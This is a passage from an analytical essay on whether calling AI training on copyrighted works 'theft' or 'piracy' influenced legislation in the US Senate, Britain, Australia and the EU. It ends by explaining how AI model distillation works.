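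| Matthew Sag | Law professor at Emory University | A model learns "like a student" | No major change to copyright law |
| Karla Ortiz | Artist, and a plaintiff against the makers of image generators | Companies had "taken" and "stolen" artists' work | Laws requiring consent, credit, payment and transparency |
| Jeffrey Harleston | General counsel of Universal Music Group | Companies use artists' work "without authorization" | Consent, a federal right of publicity and information about training data |

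A witness could say that a model "learns" without supporting copying without payment. Adobe had trained its image generator on pictures it had licensed, along with some openly licensed pictures and some whose copyright had expired. Stability had trained on about two billion images from the internet. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about payment, Brooks said that "there is no arrangement in place" for them.

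Sag used the comparison more carefully than President Trump did two years later. He told the senators not to picture a model as a scribe copying manuscripts in a monastery. But he also said that a company copies works when it assembles and prepares its training data, and that it needs a fair use justification to do so. The phrase "the model learned from her novel" leaves out this copying.

Ortiz said "stolen" once, but her main phrase was that companies used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation". The phrase also appears in the statement she submitted beforehand, *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023). It covers the complaints behind "theft", "plagiarism" and "piracy" without using those words, and Congress could require consent, credit and compensation by law.

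The senators used the vocabulary loosely. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said fair use had become a "fairly useful way to steal" in the music business. Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, joked about setting "Don't steal my IP" to the tune of "Who Let the Dogs Out". He had also asked the witnesses, noting the irony, which foreign governments' policies Congress should steal. IPWatchdog's report on the hearing, *Senate IP Subcommittee Mulls Federal Right of Publicity* (2023), portrays the panel as balanced and most senators as sympathetic to the human creators.

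They mostly asked practical questions, such as how an artist could opt out, whether a finished model can unlearn a picture, and whether people need a federal right against AI copies of their voices. Coons, Tillis, Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar all took part and later sponsored the NO FAKES Act, the bill on digital replicas, which does not cover training. Harleston and Rao had both asked for a law roughly like this, and Brooks said there might be a case for one on voices. Agreement among witnesses who disagreed about training may have helped the bill more than any label did.

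### "Too Big to Prosecute?"

Two years later, the subject came before a different subcommittee, the one on crime and counterterrorism. Its chair, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, held a hearing on July 16, 2025 called "Too Big to Prosecute?" The title implies that there is something to prosecute. The subtitle is a little milder, comparing training to eating by referring to the industry's "mass ingestion" of copyrighted works.

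The transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026) shows a less balanced panel than in 2023. Two of the five witnesses in 2023 worked for companies that build AI. None of the five in 2026 did, and four of them thought the companies had done wrong.

The facts had changed too. Authors suing Meta had obtained its employees' messages about downloading books from pirate sites, and three weeks before the 2025 hearing Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. "Piracy" therefore described known conduct, which nobody had mentioned at the 2023 hearing.

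Hawley opened by calling the subject "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". He said he meant downloads from pirate sites, for which the FBI had gone after individuals, and not the scouring of the internet for publicly available material. But he also said that companies "are training their models on stolen material, period", which moves the accusation from the download to the training. He also claimed larger quantities than Maxwell Pritt, the first witness, who spoke of "many millions of works". Hawley spoke of "every book and every article ever written" and later of "billions of books", far more than the number of different books in the world.

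Pritt told the senators that he represents authors suing Meta. The best-known phrase from the hearing comes from his written statement, *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (Pritt, 2025), which describes "what is likely the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". When he spoke, he softened this to "likely the largest infringement" by American companies. Giella's account for Newsweek quotes "piracy" and leaves out "likely".

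His written statement uses "piracy" mostly in its strict sense, to describe how a company obtained its copies. According to Pritt, Meta downloaded 2.2 million books from the pirate site Library Genesis after its AI team sought legal approval in October 2022 for what it called exploration. It briefly considered licences, discussing budgets of up to $200 million, and then dropped them. Between April and July 2024 it downloaded over 134 terabytes from pirate sites using BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta uploaded more than 40 terabytes that way. Uploading matters because a company that distributes copies to strangers can't easily say that it was only training a model.

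Among the books Meta had taken, Pritt also listed twelve by members of the subcommittee, including three by Hawley and four by Ted Cruz. He added books by every president and vice president of this century, among them *The Art of the Deal*, which he credited to Donald Trump without mentioning his co-author, Tony Schwartz. By this account, several senators were victims of the conduct they were investigating. Of the five subcommittee members on the list, only Hawley attended, though Senate business had forced a change of time that day. Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat, was the only other subcommittee member present, and Peter Welch of Vermont joined them from the full committee.

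Pritt said that Meta's employees paid attention to labels too, and began to call the pirated data sets "external" or "publicly available". He also quoted an internal memo warning that press coverage about pirated data "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". This is some of the best evidence that "piracy" has political force, because it comes from people who wanted the word kept out of the news. But it is evidence only of what they feared, and nobody has shown that any regulator changed position when the news came out.

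Durbin unintentionally showed how a label can move from one speaker to another when he said that, "as Anthropic's CEO put it", the company could have bought books but preferred to steal them. The word "steal" was Judge Alsup's. The CEO, Dario Amodei, had written only of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". A listener would have thought that Amodei had admitted to stealing.

The novelist David Baldacci testified that his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot like one of his novels, and that within about five seconds it had produced three pages with his kind of twists, his plot lines and his characters' names. He said he felt as if someone had backed a truck up to his imagination and stolen everything in it.

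Baldacci also answered the argument that a model only does what a young writer does. He had read everything by John Irving in college, but none of his own novels reads like Irving's, partly because he could not remember every line. This is a good point about memory and scale, but it is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT had stored, because a model could learn Baldacci's plots and characters from reviews and summaries. He had better evidence of the copying itself, since he said AI companies appeared to have conceded using at least 44 of his novels. Copyright may protect a detailed plot or a well-drawn character, but it doesn't protect his general style, which was a large part of what he felt he had lost. When Durbin asked whether he guarded against plagiarism while writing, Baldacci began his answer with "I am pirated a lot".

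Two professors supported the accusation. Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, who has studied piracy for 25 years, said that a review of more than 40 published papers had found that piracy reduces creators' income and the incentive to invest in new work. He expected training on pirated books to do the same. His prediction is reasonable for lost sales of copies, but the research he cited was about consumers who download films and music they might have bought, not companies that train models.

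Bhamati Viswanathan of New England Law School compared the companies to a drag racer who buys a stolen car, and called it "a crime compounding a crime". Yet when Hawley asked why companies want whole books instead of dictionaries, she used the companies' favourite comparison to explain the technology, saying that models learn syntax and structure and "learn how we learn language".

### The dissent, and the question of crime

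Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was the only witness to defend the companies' legal position. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025), he argued that training serves a highly transformative purpose. He pointed out that university researchers, not companies, had discovered that models improve when they train on much more data. He also cited Trump's executive order making leadership in AI a national priority, and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He advised Congress to wait for the courts.

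Lee also objected to the word "piracy". He said the courts were still deciding whether a company may download from a pirate site to train a model, so calling the download piracy was "begging the question". He argued in writing that the fair use statute doesn't require a lawful copy, although Congress wrote that requirement into other exceptions.

The objection is weak against calling the books "pirated", since hardly anyone disputes that Library Genesis deals in pirated books, and Meta's own staff called them that. It is sound against saying that Meta "pirated" them, because that depends on whether Meta's own copying was fair use. Pritt replied that no court had ever held "rank piracy" to be fair, and that the judge in the Meta case had not yet ruled on the uploading. Lee agreed that the uploading "may well be infringement".

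The witnesses were less sure that Meta's copying was a crime. Criminal infringement must be wilful and, in the cases relevant here, for commercial gain. Viswanathan thought Meta's messages showed both. Lee answered that wilfulness means knowing the copying is illegal, which is hard to prove while the law is unsettled. Lee also said that the judge had seen the same messages alongside advice from Meta's lawyers. When Durbin asked Pritt whether it was a crime, Pritt left the question to the professors and spoke only about civil liability.

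Hawley attacked Lee's claim that a lead in AI would benefit "the United States". He asked whether Baldacci was a citizen of the United States, and said that Lee really meant "certain multinational corporations". The question was fair, because gains to a country's companies may not reach its authors. But Lee could have replied that Americans who use the models benefit too.

Hawley said, "If this isn't infringement, Congress needs to do something." He was using "theft" as a moral judgment, one he would hold even if the courts found no infringement. Robertson and Whitford (2025), in *US Senator Hawley blasts AI companies for 'theft' of copyrighted works*, noted that he called the practice immoral even though two judges had just found training to be fair use.

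### What the bills would do

Five days after the hearing, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a federal tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Hawley had asked why nobody was prosecuting the companies, but the bill contains no criminal penalty and does not use the word "theft".

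The bill covers anything that an individual creates and copyright protects, registered or not, so it would cover the novelist's book. A company that "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" the book without her express prior consent would owe her money. The bill's definition of that phrase expressly includes training a generative AI system that the company sells or otherwise uses. She could recover the greatest of her actual losses, three times the company's profits from using her work, and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees. She could also ask a court to order the company to stop. The company could not hide her consent in its terms of service or hold her to an agreement to arbitrate disputes privately.

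The bill's words "appropriates" and "exploits" still express disapproval, but they appear in a list with the neutral "uses" and "collects". They are close to "unauthorized use" and "misappropriation", the terms Stuart Green recommended for copying. Triple profits and punitive damages are punishments, so the bill keeps part of the remedy that "theft" implies, in the form of money.

The bill goes much further than the hearing, where witnesses talked mainly about pirated books. It would also cover a company that bought a novel in a shop and trained on it without the author's consent. It doesn't mention fair use, so a court would have to decide whether training that copyright law permits could still break the new rule. Only an "individual" could sue, which would exclude record companies and newspapers, some of the loudest complainants.

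The TRAIN Act (Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act) is older than the hearing. Welch had a version by November 2024 (U.S. Senate, *TRAIN Act*, 2024), and he sponsored a new one in 2025 with Blackburn, Hawley and the California Democrat Adam Schiff. Giella reports that Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026.

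A novelist usually can't tell whether a company trained on her book, a problem the TRAIN Act tries to address. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *TRAIN Act of 2025 Section by Section Summary* (2025), she would swear to a good-faith belief that it did, and a federal court would issue a subpoena for records "sufficient to identify with certainty" whether her book was in the training data. She could ask only about her own work. If the company ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied her book unless the company proved otherwise.

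That presumption would cover only copying, not infringement, so the company could still argue fair use. Anthropic and Meta fought their cases mainly on fair use, so the presumption would have given the authors who sued them little help. It would help a novelist whose book appears on no leaked list and who must first prove that the company copied it.

In the 2024 text the developer simply "used" works "to train" a model. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *TRAIN Act of 2025 One Pager* (2025), mentions piracy as a procedural precedent. Since 1998 copyright owners have been able to subpoena an internet provider to identify a customer they suspect of infringement, and the bill would adapt that process. The title of a press release, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators*, goes on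 to call the conduct "unauthorized AI training". Ortiz and Harleston asked for disclosure at the 2023 hearing, so the TRAIN Act follows the requests made there more than the accusations of 2025.

According to Giella, two other federal proposals would, like Hawley's bill, make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. The COPIED Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would let creators attach information about a work's origin and would forbid companies to train on the marked work without consent. This is a form of the "Do Not Train" tag that Adobe wanted. The other proposal, a discussion draft by Blackburn, is named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, although President Trump has defended unlicensed training.

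Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's AB 412, a disclosure bill, in 2025. As introduced, it would require developers to record the copyrighted works they knowingly train on and to answer copyright owners who ask about their own works. It would give a novelist information without settling whether the company had done wrong.

Sponsors like memorable acronyms, and these sponsors chose "TRAIN" and "COPIED", two of the least accusing words in the dispute. The reason is probably practical, since a judge applying a statute has to decide whether somebody did what it describes. If Congress wrote "steal", it would still have to define stealing to include a company that leaves the author with her book, and judges would then apply that definition rather than the ordinary meaning of the word. The phrase "without express, prior consent" covers the same complaint and is easier to apply.

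### Transformation, prosperity and national security

The Trump administration took the opposite position within days of Hawley's hearing. On July 23, 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which avoided the copyright question, according to IAPP's *Fair use or free ride*. Trump addressed the question in a speech that day, comparing training to reading.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. It said the administration believes that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledged that others disagree and said the courts should decide. According to Giella, the White House also asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges resolve the fair use question, and to consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law.

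If Congress followed this advice, it could not pass Hawley's bill, which would make companies liable whatever judges decided about fair use. It could probably still pass the TRAIN Act, because access to records leaves the fair use question open. The White House's choice to leave the matter to the courts is therefore less neutral than it sounds. If Congress does nothing, companies can keep training while the cases continue, though they risk paying damages if they lose.

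The Justice Department went further on September 1, 2026, when it filed a statement of interest in the Manhattan case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The government can file such a statement in a private lawsuit without the judge's permission, and the judge can ignore it. Its main word was "transformative". *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) quotes the department's claim, drawn from the rulings in the Anthropic and Meta cases, that training is transformative, "spectacularly so". The department also wrote that OpenAI uses articles in a process "to learn and act on statistical patterns in written text". Here "learn" describes the technology, and the argument doesn't depend on comparing models to schoolchildren or to people reading in libraries.

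The lawyers rejected market dilution, arguing that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such. They also treated training and outputs as separate questions, so their defence of training would not excuse a chatbot that reproduces an article. Sag, the professor who had told senators in 2023 that models learn like students, broadly agreed. But he thought the lawyers should have explained better why licensing can't work for billions of separate works.

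The rest of the filing was about national interests. The Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reports that the department warned that a win for the publishers would slow "creative and scientific progress" and hinder "American prosperity". The department added that models can help security officials draw conclusions from facts in the news, including the *Times*. This language is as favourable to AI training as "theft" is hostile to it. Someone who believes a lawsuit threatens national security will want a very good reason to let it succeed.

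The *Times* replied that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against creators "whose work they stole", a harsher verb than its spokesman used when the newspaper sued in 2023.

The filing did not reflect a settled view across the government. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise*, report from unnamed sources that neither the Copyright Office nor the Patent and Trademark Office had expected it. The Copyright Office's May 2025 report had taken market dilution seriously. Trump dismissed the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the day after that report came out, and she is suing to keep her job. Fischer and Flynn also report a publisher's complaint that the department called licensing cumbersome without saying whether it was feasible.

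The Justice Department would also have to answer Hawley's question about prosecution. Its prosecutors once told the Supreme Court that unlicensed Elvis records were stolen goods. In September 2026 its lawyers were defending unlicensed training, which is different conduct. The passages that Sag and the Associated Press quote from their filing don't deal with downloads from pirate sites.

### Did the words move the bills?

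The TRAIN Act and the COPIED Act both existed before Hawley spoke of the largest theft in American history, so his hearing can't have produced them. His own bill came five days after the hearing, but that is a short time to write a bill that defines "covered data" in such detail, so he had probably planned the two together.

Hawley also chose the hearing's title and ran the hearing. One of his three books that Pritt listed, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. A senator who already distrusted these companies would probably use "theft" and sponsor a bill against them whether or not the word influenced him.

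There is a better case that words helped to set the agenda. In 2023 the senators spent much of their time on voices, opt-outs and who owns what a machine produces. In 2025 they talked almost entirely about who had downloaded what and whether the downloaders knew it was illegal, the subject on which the companies looked worst. The word "piracy" probably helped to narrow the discussion, because senators could use it to sum up thousands of pages of court filings. But the filings were new, and Meta's messages would have embarrassed the company whatever the senators called the downloading. It is unclear from the record how much of the change was due to the word and how much to the evidence.

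No bill passed, but that does not show that the word "theft" failed. Only a few in every hundred bills in Congress become law, and most die without any argument about vocabulary.

Party explains some of the stalemate, though the split was not the usual one between Republicans and Democrats. Hawley and Blackburn are Republicans who worked with Democrats, and their main opponent was a Republican administration. Its opposition should matter more than the number of sponsors, because a president can veto a bill and party leaders seldom bring one to a vote against his wishes.

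Organised interests also backed both sides. The Recording Academy, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild support the TRAIN Act. The record of the 2025 hearing includes ten outside documents, mostly from groups such as the Motion Picture Association and the Association of American Publishers, and none from a company known mainly for building AI models. The AI companies were absent from the hearing but still had influence, since the administration adopted their view of the law. It is impossible to tell from a transcript how much lobbying contributed to that.

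The rivalry with China may have been the strongest argument against new rules, and it did not depend on what anyone called the copying. Lee cited it and quoted David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the country would lose the race without fair use. Hawley countered at the hearing that when companies say "we can't let China beat us", they mean "let us steal everything from you". Pritt called the argument "nonsense" aloud and its premise "simply untrue" in writing. He too wanted Congress to secure American "dominance", but he denied that this meant excusing piracy.

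A researcher could test the words' influence on Congress a little better than anyone has so far. She could find senators who had taken no position before July 2025, record when each began to say "theft" or "piracy", and check whether they then sponsored a bill more often than similar colleagues who used other words. She has little time to collect the first set of names, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

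## Campaigns over copyright exceptions in Britain, the EU and Australia

US senators who spoke of theft wanted Congress to pass a new law, but campaigners in Britain and Australia wanted their governments to reject proposed exceptions that would let companies train AI on copyrighted works without asking the owners. The European Union already had such an exception, so critics there had to argue for changing a rule that companies were relying on.

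### Britain's preferred option

On December 17, 2024, the Labour government asked the public whether to widen Britain's copyright exception for data mining, which covers only non-commercial research. It offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless the copyright owner had opted out. The government said it preferred the opt-out, along with more openness about training data, which would have brought Britain close to Article 4 of the EU directive.

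The consultation received 11,520 replies, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 81% favoured requiring licences in all cases, 10% favoured no change, and 3% backed the government's preferred option. The earlier figure of 88% for licences counts only the online questionnaire, while the 81% also includes emailed replies. Many people had copied or adapted template answers circulated by interested organisations and individuals, and officials counted each reply separately. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how well the creative industries had organised than of what the British public thought.

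Few AI companies supported the opt-out either. Several developers of large models expected that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be useless. Individual artists feared that opting out would take so much work that hardly any of them would manage it, and that companies would get nearly everything for free. The government later admitted that it could not forecast which would happen. Opt-out tools such as robots.txt already existed, but respondents largely disagreed about how well they worked and how easy they were to use.

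The creative industries also objected on principle. UK Music, a trade body, told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Dan Conway of the Publishers Association used the language of crime, warning of "a US tech-led heist of UK copyrighted works" (Music Business Worldwide, *UK's House of Lords votes to strengthen copyright protections in AI*).

On the consultation's last day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Ed Newton-Rex, who had written the one-sentence statement against unlicensed training, organised the album.

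"Legalise" implies that the copying was already illegal. That claim was stronger in Britain than in the United States, because Britain has no general fair use rule and a company that copies novels there to train a commercial model normally needs a licence. But the large developers told the government that they train their models outside Britain, usually in the United States, and the law of the country where the copying happens applies. Much of what the musicians called theft may therefore have broken no British law, and a British exception would have made less difference to those companies than the album suggested.

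### Five votes in the House of Lords

Ministers had heard the word "theft" before they chose their preferred option. On November 19, 2024, four weeks before the consultation opened, Beeban Kidron, a film director and non-party member of the House of Lords, cited a newspaper trade body's view that AI developers' unlicensed use of creative work "represents IP theft on a mass scale". Her speech is in Parliament's official record, Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

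The bill under debate covered subjects such as digital identity checks and the use of public data, and did not change copyright law. Kidron tried to amend it to make AI companies disclose which works they had copied. Peers backed versions of her proposal five times in 2025, but the House of Commons, where Labour has a large majority, kept rejecting them.

| Date | For | Against | What peers voted for |
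|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 145 | 126 | Copyright and transparency rules for AI companies |
| May 12 | 272 | 125 | Disclosure of the works used, with a regulator to enforce it |
| May 19 | 287 | 118 | A power for ministers to make disclosure rules after publishing a report |
| June 2 | 242 | 116 | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on disclosure |
| June 4 | 221 | 116 | The same as on June 2 |

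The first two counts come from Music Business Worldwide's *UK government faces second House of Lords defeat over AI copyright rules*, the third from the law firm BCLP's *AI and copyright*, the fourth from the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and the last from PC Gamer's *'Widespread theft'*.

The language had escalated by June 2, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. Kidron said there was "no argument that copyright material is being stolen" and accused the government of supporting "thieves to continue their plunder". Another peer said American companies claimed a right to "rob, rape and pillage" intellectual property. Michael Dobbs, who wrote *House of Cards*, asked whether ministers had made a secret promise to Washington and whether this was "a digital Munich".

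The amendment they were supporting contains no such words. It refers to "copyright infringement" and would have required ministers to publish a draft bill that would make companies tell owners which works they used, how they got them and from whom. As in Congress, the accusation appeared only in speeches, where peers used it to explain why disclosure was urgent, since owners can't enforce their rights if they can't see what a company has copied.

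"Theft" also suited people who agreed on little else. The two main arguments for calling AI training theft are that it takes private property and that it leaves workers unpaid. Michael Forsyth, a Conservative, used both within a few minutes. He said that protecting private property was central to a free society, and then that workers are entitled to decent pay for what they do, an idea he traced to his student days as a socialist.

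The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, asked peers at the start to avoid "the language of betrayal and conflict". Forsyth replied that a minister who complains about tone has lost the argument. Jones herself spoke of balance, using phrases such as "innovation and creativity, transparency and access, recognition and reward". She argued that Parliament should not settle one part of the question while officials were still reading 11,500 replies. Kidron answered that it was not balanced to stand by while one industry stole from another.

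Peers mostly voted by party. On June 2, Labour peers supported the government by 110 to 7, and other peers backed Kidron by 235 to 6. According to Newton-Rex, the Conservatives had largely abstained in January. In June, 95 of them voted with Kidron. Without them she would have had 147 votes, close to the 145 she had in January. Her larger majorities were probably due more to Conservatives turning up to vote than to peers changing sides. As the opposition, the Conservatives had reasons to defeat the government whatever they thought of AI.

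Some press coverage misdescribed the bill. PC Gamer's headline put "Widespread theft" in quotation marks and described a bill "allowing AI companies to scrape any data they like". The bill did not allow this. The opt-out exception was in the separate consultation, and the peers wanted a duty of disclosure.

The two houses agreed on the bill on June 11, 2025, without Kidron's amendment, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). But the government had to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic assessment within nine months. Earlier that month, the Labour peer Roger Liddle had told Kidron that she had won, because no government could now ignore her concerns. She said that to her, winning meant having an amendment in the bill.

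### The retreat of March 2026

Liddle was partly right. On March 18, 2026, the government said in its report that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Liz Kendall, who had replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

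The government cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and how quickly AI and other countries' laws were changing. The point about evidence is the most specific. Developers consider energy costs and computing power as well as copyright when choosing where to train, so a British exception might have cost authors licence fees without attracting much training to Britain. The Startup Coalition, which favoured looser rules, had told the government that companies would train on British data whatever British copyright owners decided, and that Britain would only miss out on the economic benefit. Ministers could read that as a reason to adopt the exception or as a sign that it would achieve little.

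The government also declined to do most of what the 81% wanted. It did not propose a disclosure law, preferring to develop "best practice" with the industry. It decided against applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, because companies might stop offering them in Britain. The government described training as learning, the companies' preferred term, but still decided not to legalise it. Its report states that models "learn" from works, "but they would not be able to learn without human creativity".

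Twelve days earlier, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) had urged ministers to give up the opt-out plan. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee thought that British copyright law was sound and that the threat came from unlicensed use and too little transparency. The British Copyright Council's *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report* quotes the committee's chair, Barbara Keeley, as saying that AI may bring growth in the future, but the creative industries "create jobs and economic value now". The committee's report probably didn't cause the retreat, because the *Financial Times* was already reporting as it came out that ministers would delay any change, according to *Lords warn UK risks sacrificing creative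 sector for uncertain AI gains* (2026).

### Australia's refusal

Australia had no exception for text and data mining. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested one in a report, according to Complete Music Update's *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception* (2025). The Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council and several global technology companies were pushing for looser rules. Scott Farquhar, a founder of the software company Atlassian, led the lobbying, and people in the industry called their proposal "fair use", according to Mumbrella's *Albanese rules out AI copyright law exception*. That is the name of the American rule, and the word "fair" helps make the proposal sound reasonable.

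The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists and performers, ran "Stop AI Theft", the main Australian campaign against copyright exceptions for AI training. The union's chief executive, Erin Madeley, called AI companies' use of people's work "theft, plain and simple". An open letter to the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X said of the signatories' work, "you are stealing it".

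The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception on October 26, 2025, so only campaign activity before that date could have influenced the decision. Global Voices (2026), an international news site, does not say when the campaign began, but reports that it held talks with technology companies in August 2025, the month of the Productivity Commission's report. On September 9, the rapper Briggs told a parliamentary inquiry that it would be "hard to get the genie back in the bottle" if companies could use artists' work without paying, according to Region (2025). The campaign posts that Global Voices reproduces, with the hashtag #PayUp, date from January and February 2026, after the decision.

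The campaigners had asked for things that defeating an exception would not give them. In July 2024 the MEAA told a Senate committee that it wanted payment for work already used, disclosure of training data, and a right to opt out of training. Seven months later, British artists rejected an opt-out as unfair. The two positions are compatible, because an opt-out is an improvement for someone who believes companies will copy her work anyway, but a loss for someone who believes the law already forbids the copying.

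Rowland talked about fairness and certainty. The government's statement, in Australian Arts Review's *Federal Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, said that the proposal would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", and that ruling it out gave creators "certainty". The campaigners had defined theft in very similar terms, so the government had apparently accepted their framing without using the word. Similarly, ARIA (2025), the recording industry's trade association, welcomed the decision as a victory for "consent, control, and compensation", almost the words Karla Ortiz had used in the US Senate.

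After the refusal, Australia had still not decided how companies should pay. Rowland gave that question to a group of copyright and technology representatives, who were to discuss licensing, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*.

### The European Parliament's requests

A novelist in France starts from a weaker position than one in Britain or Australia. On the prevailing view, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive already lets a company with lawful access to her book train on it unless she has opted out. If she hasn't, calling the copying theft would mean accusing the company of something the law, on that view, allows.

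This may be one reason why the European Parliament chose different words. On March 10, 2026, it adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The text doesn't use "theft". In it, Parliament accuses AI providers of "widespread violation of copyright rules", including using "pirated sources" and ignoring opt-outs, and calls the result a "misappropriation of value". "Misappropriation" is one of the words that Stuart Green recommended instead of "theft". The members were willing to use strong language, since they also warned that AI-made content poses "an existential risk to European society and democracy". They wrote, without comment, that AI systems "learn patterns and structures" from their training data.

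They asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to make opting out of the exception workable rather than to abolish the exception. They wanted a few standard opt-out formats and a register run by the EU's intellectual property office. They also asked for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. If a company failed to provide one, courts would presume that it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. This presumption is stronger than the one in America's TRAIN Act.

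The Parliament also wanted the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences, look for a way to pay copyright owners for past use, and reject any scheme in which a company pays a flat fee for everything. It wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and models that break the rules to be kept off the market. Eight days later, the British government declined to go that far.

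The members defended all this as protection of property, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, and also as good economics. They argued that Europe would need a paid creative sector to supply high-quality training data. But the resolution had no legal force, as Initiative Urheberrecht (2026), a German alliance of authors' groups, acknowledged while celebrating it. The European Commission welcomed the text in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It said that it was reviewing the exception and would "explore the need for adjustments", but it did not promise a new law. It also noted that the EU's highest court would soon rule on how the exception works.

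### Word, fame, money and evidence

Britain is the best place to look for causes because its government changed its mind between December 2024 and March 2026. Ministers had already heard the word "theft" in the Lords before they announced their preference, so its use alone probably doesn't explain the change. The word may have helped to recruit people later, and the silent album is a good example of how. But the sentence that the government chose to quote from the template replies makes a different objection, that the opt-out "would disproportionately harm small creators".

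The size of the creative industries, which campaigners often cited, had hardly changed either. *Lords warn UK risks sacrificing creative sector* compares £124 billion and 2.4 million jobs in the creative industries with £12 billion and 86,000 jobs in AI. The comparison favours the creative industries, because the official British definition of them includes software, and the AI figures leave out what other businesses gain from using AI. The European Parliament's figures have a similar problem. Parliament credited the cultural sector with about 4% of the EU's value added and 6.9% of its GDP. These measure nearly the same thing, so the two numbers must rest on different definitions of the sector. Still, the sector employs many people, and its size probably explains why ministers took its anger so seriously.

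The campaign's most famous supporters had more influence on when the issue made the news than on the outcome. Shortly before the May 12 vote, more than 400 artists and executives, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, wrote to the prime minister to ask for disclosure rules. Their names brought news coverage to a clause in a data bill, but the Commons refused to require disclosure.

The consultation replies are the best documented cause of the withdrawal. Officials read them all, and they showed that neither authors nor many of the AI companies wanted the plan. The lack of evidence that an exception would bring training to Britain also mattered, though it is a convenient reason for ministers who need to withdraw without conceding defeat. In May 2025, while peers were defeating the government, Kyle said he regretted naming a preferred option because it made the government look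 as if it had taken a side. The political pressure therefore came before the final economic assessment.

The same explanation is less certain for Australia, because its government had never backed the exception and took only ten or eleven weeks to reject its advisers' proposal. The British and Australian decisions also weren't independent. The British report mentions Australia's refusal, and campaigners in each country could point to the other.

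Comparing the three places further weakens the case that the word "theft" influenced the law. The European Parliament asked for disclosure, payment and control without using the word, while British peers used it repeatedly in asking for disclosure. Neither had won a new law by the time the Commission replied. The law on training did not change in any of the three places, which was a victory for authors in Britain and Australia, where it favoured them, and a disappointment for them in the EU, where it favoured the companies.

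The word "theft" may have been more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Opponents of a copyright exception need only make ministers doubt that it is worth the trouble, and accusing the government of legalising theft raises that doubt. Campaigners for a disclosure rule have to persuade a government to choose a regulator, set penalties and decide how much detail a small company must provide, and calling AI training theft does not settle any of those questions.

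## When AI companies call copying theft: the case of distillation

In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, both defending their own training in court, complained that Chinese companies were training on the outputs of American models. By late April a House committee had unanimously approved a bill with "theft" in its title. Authors had been accusing AI companies of theft since 2022, and Congress had done much less in response.

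### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It sends a stronger model 100,000 programming problems, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The training works as it does with the novel, but a machine produces the text, so the company can request as much as it wants on the subjects where its own model is weak.

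A student model can also train on the teacher model's reasoning and grading. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts instructing Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it already had, and others to grade answers against a list of criteria. A company can then reward its own model for earning high grades, a method called reinforcement learning.

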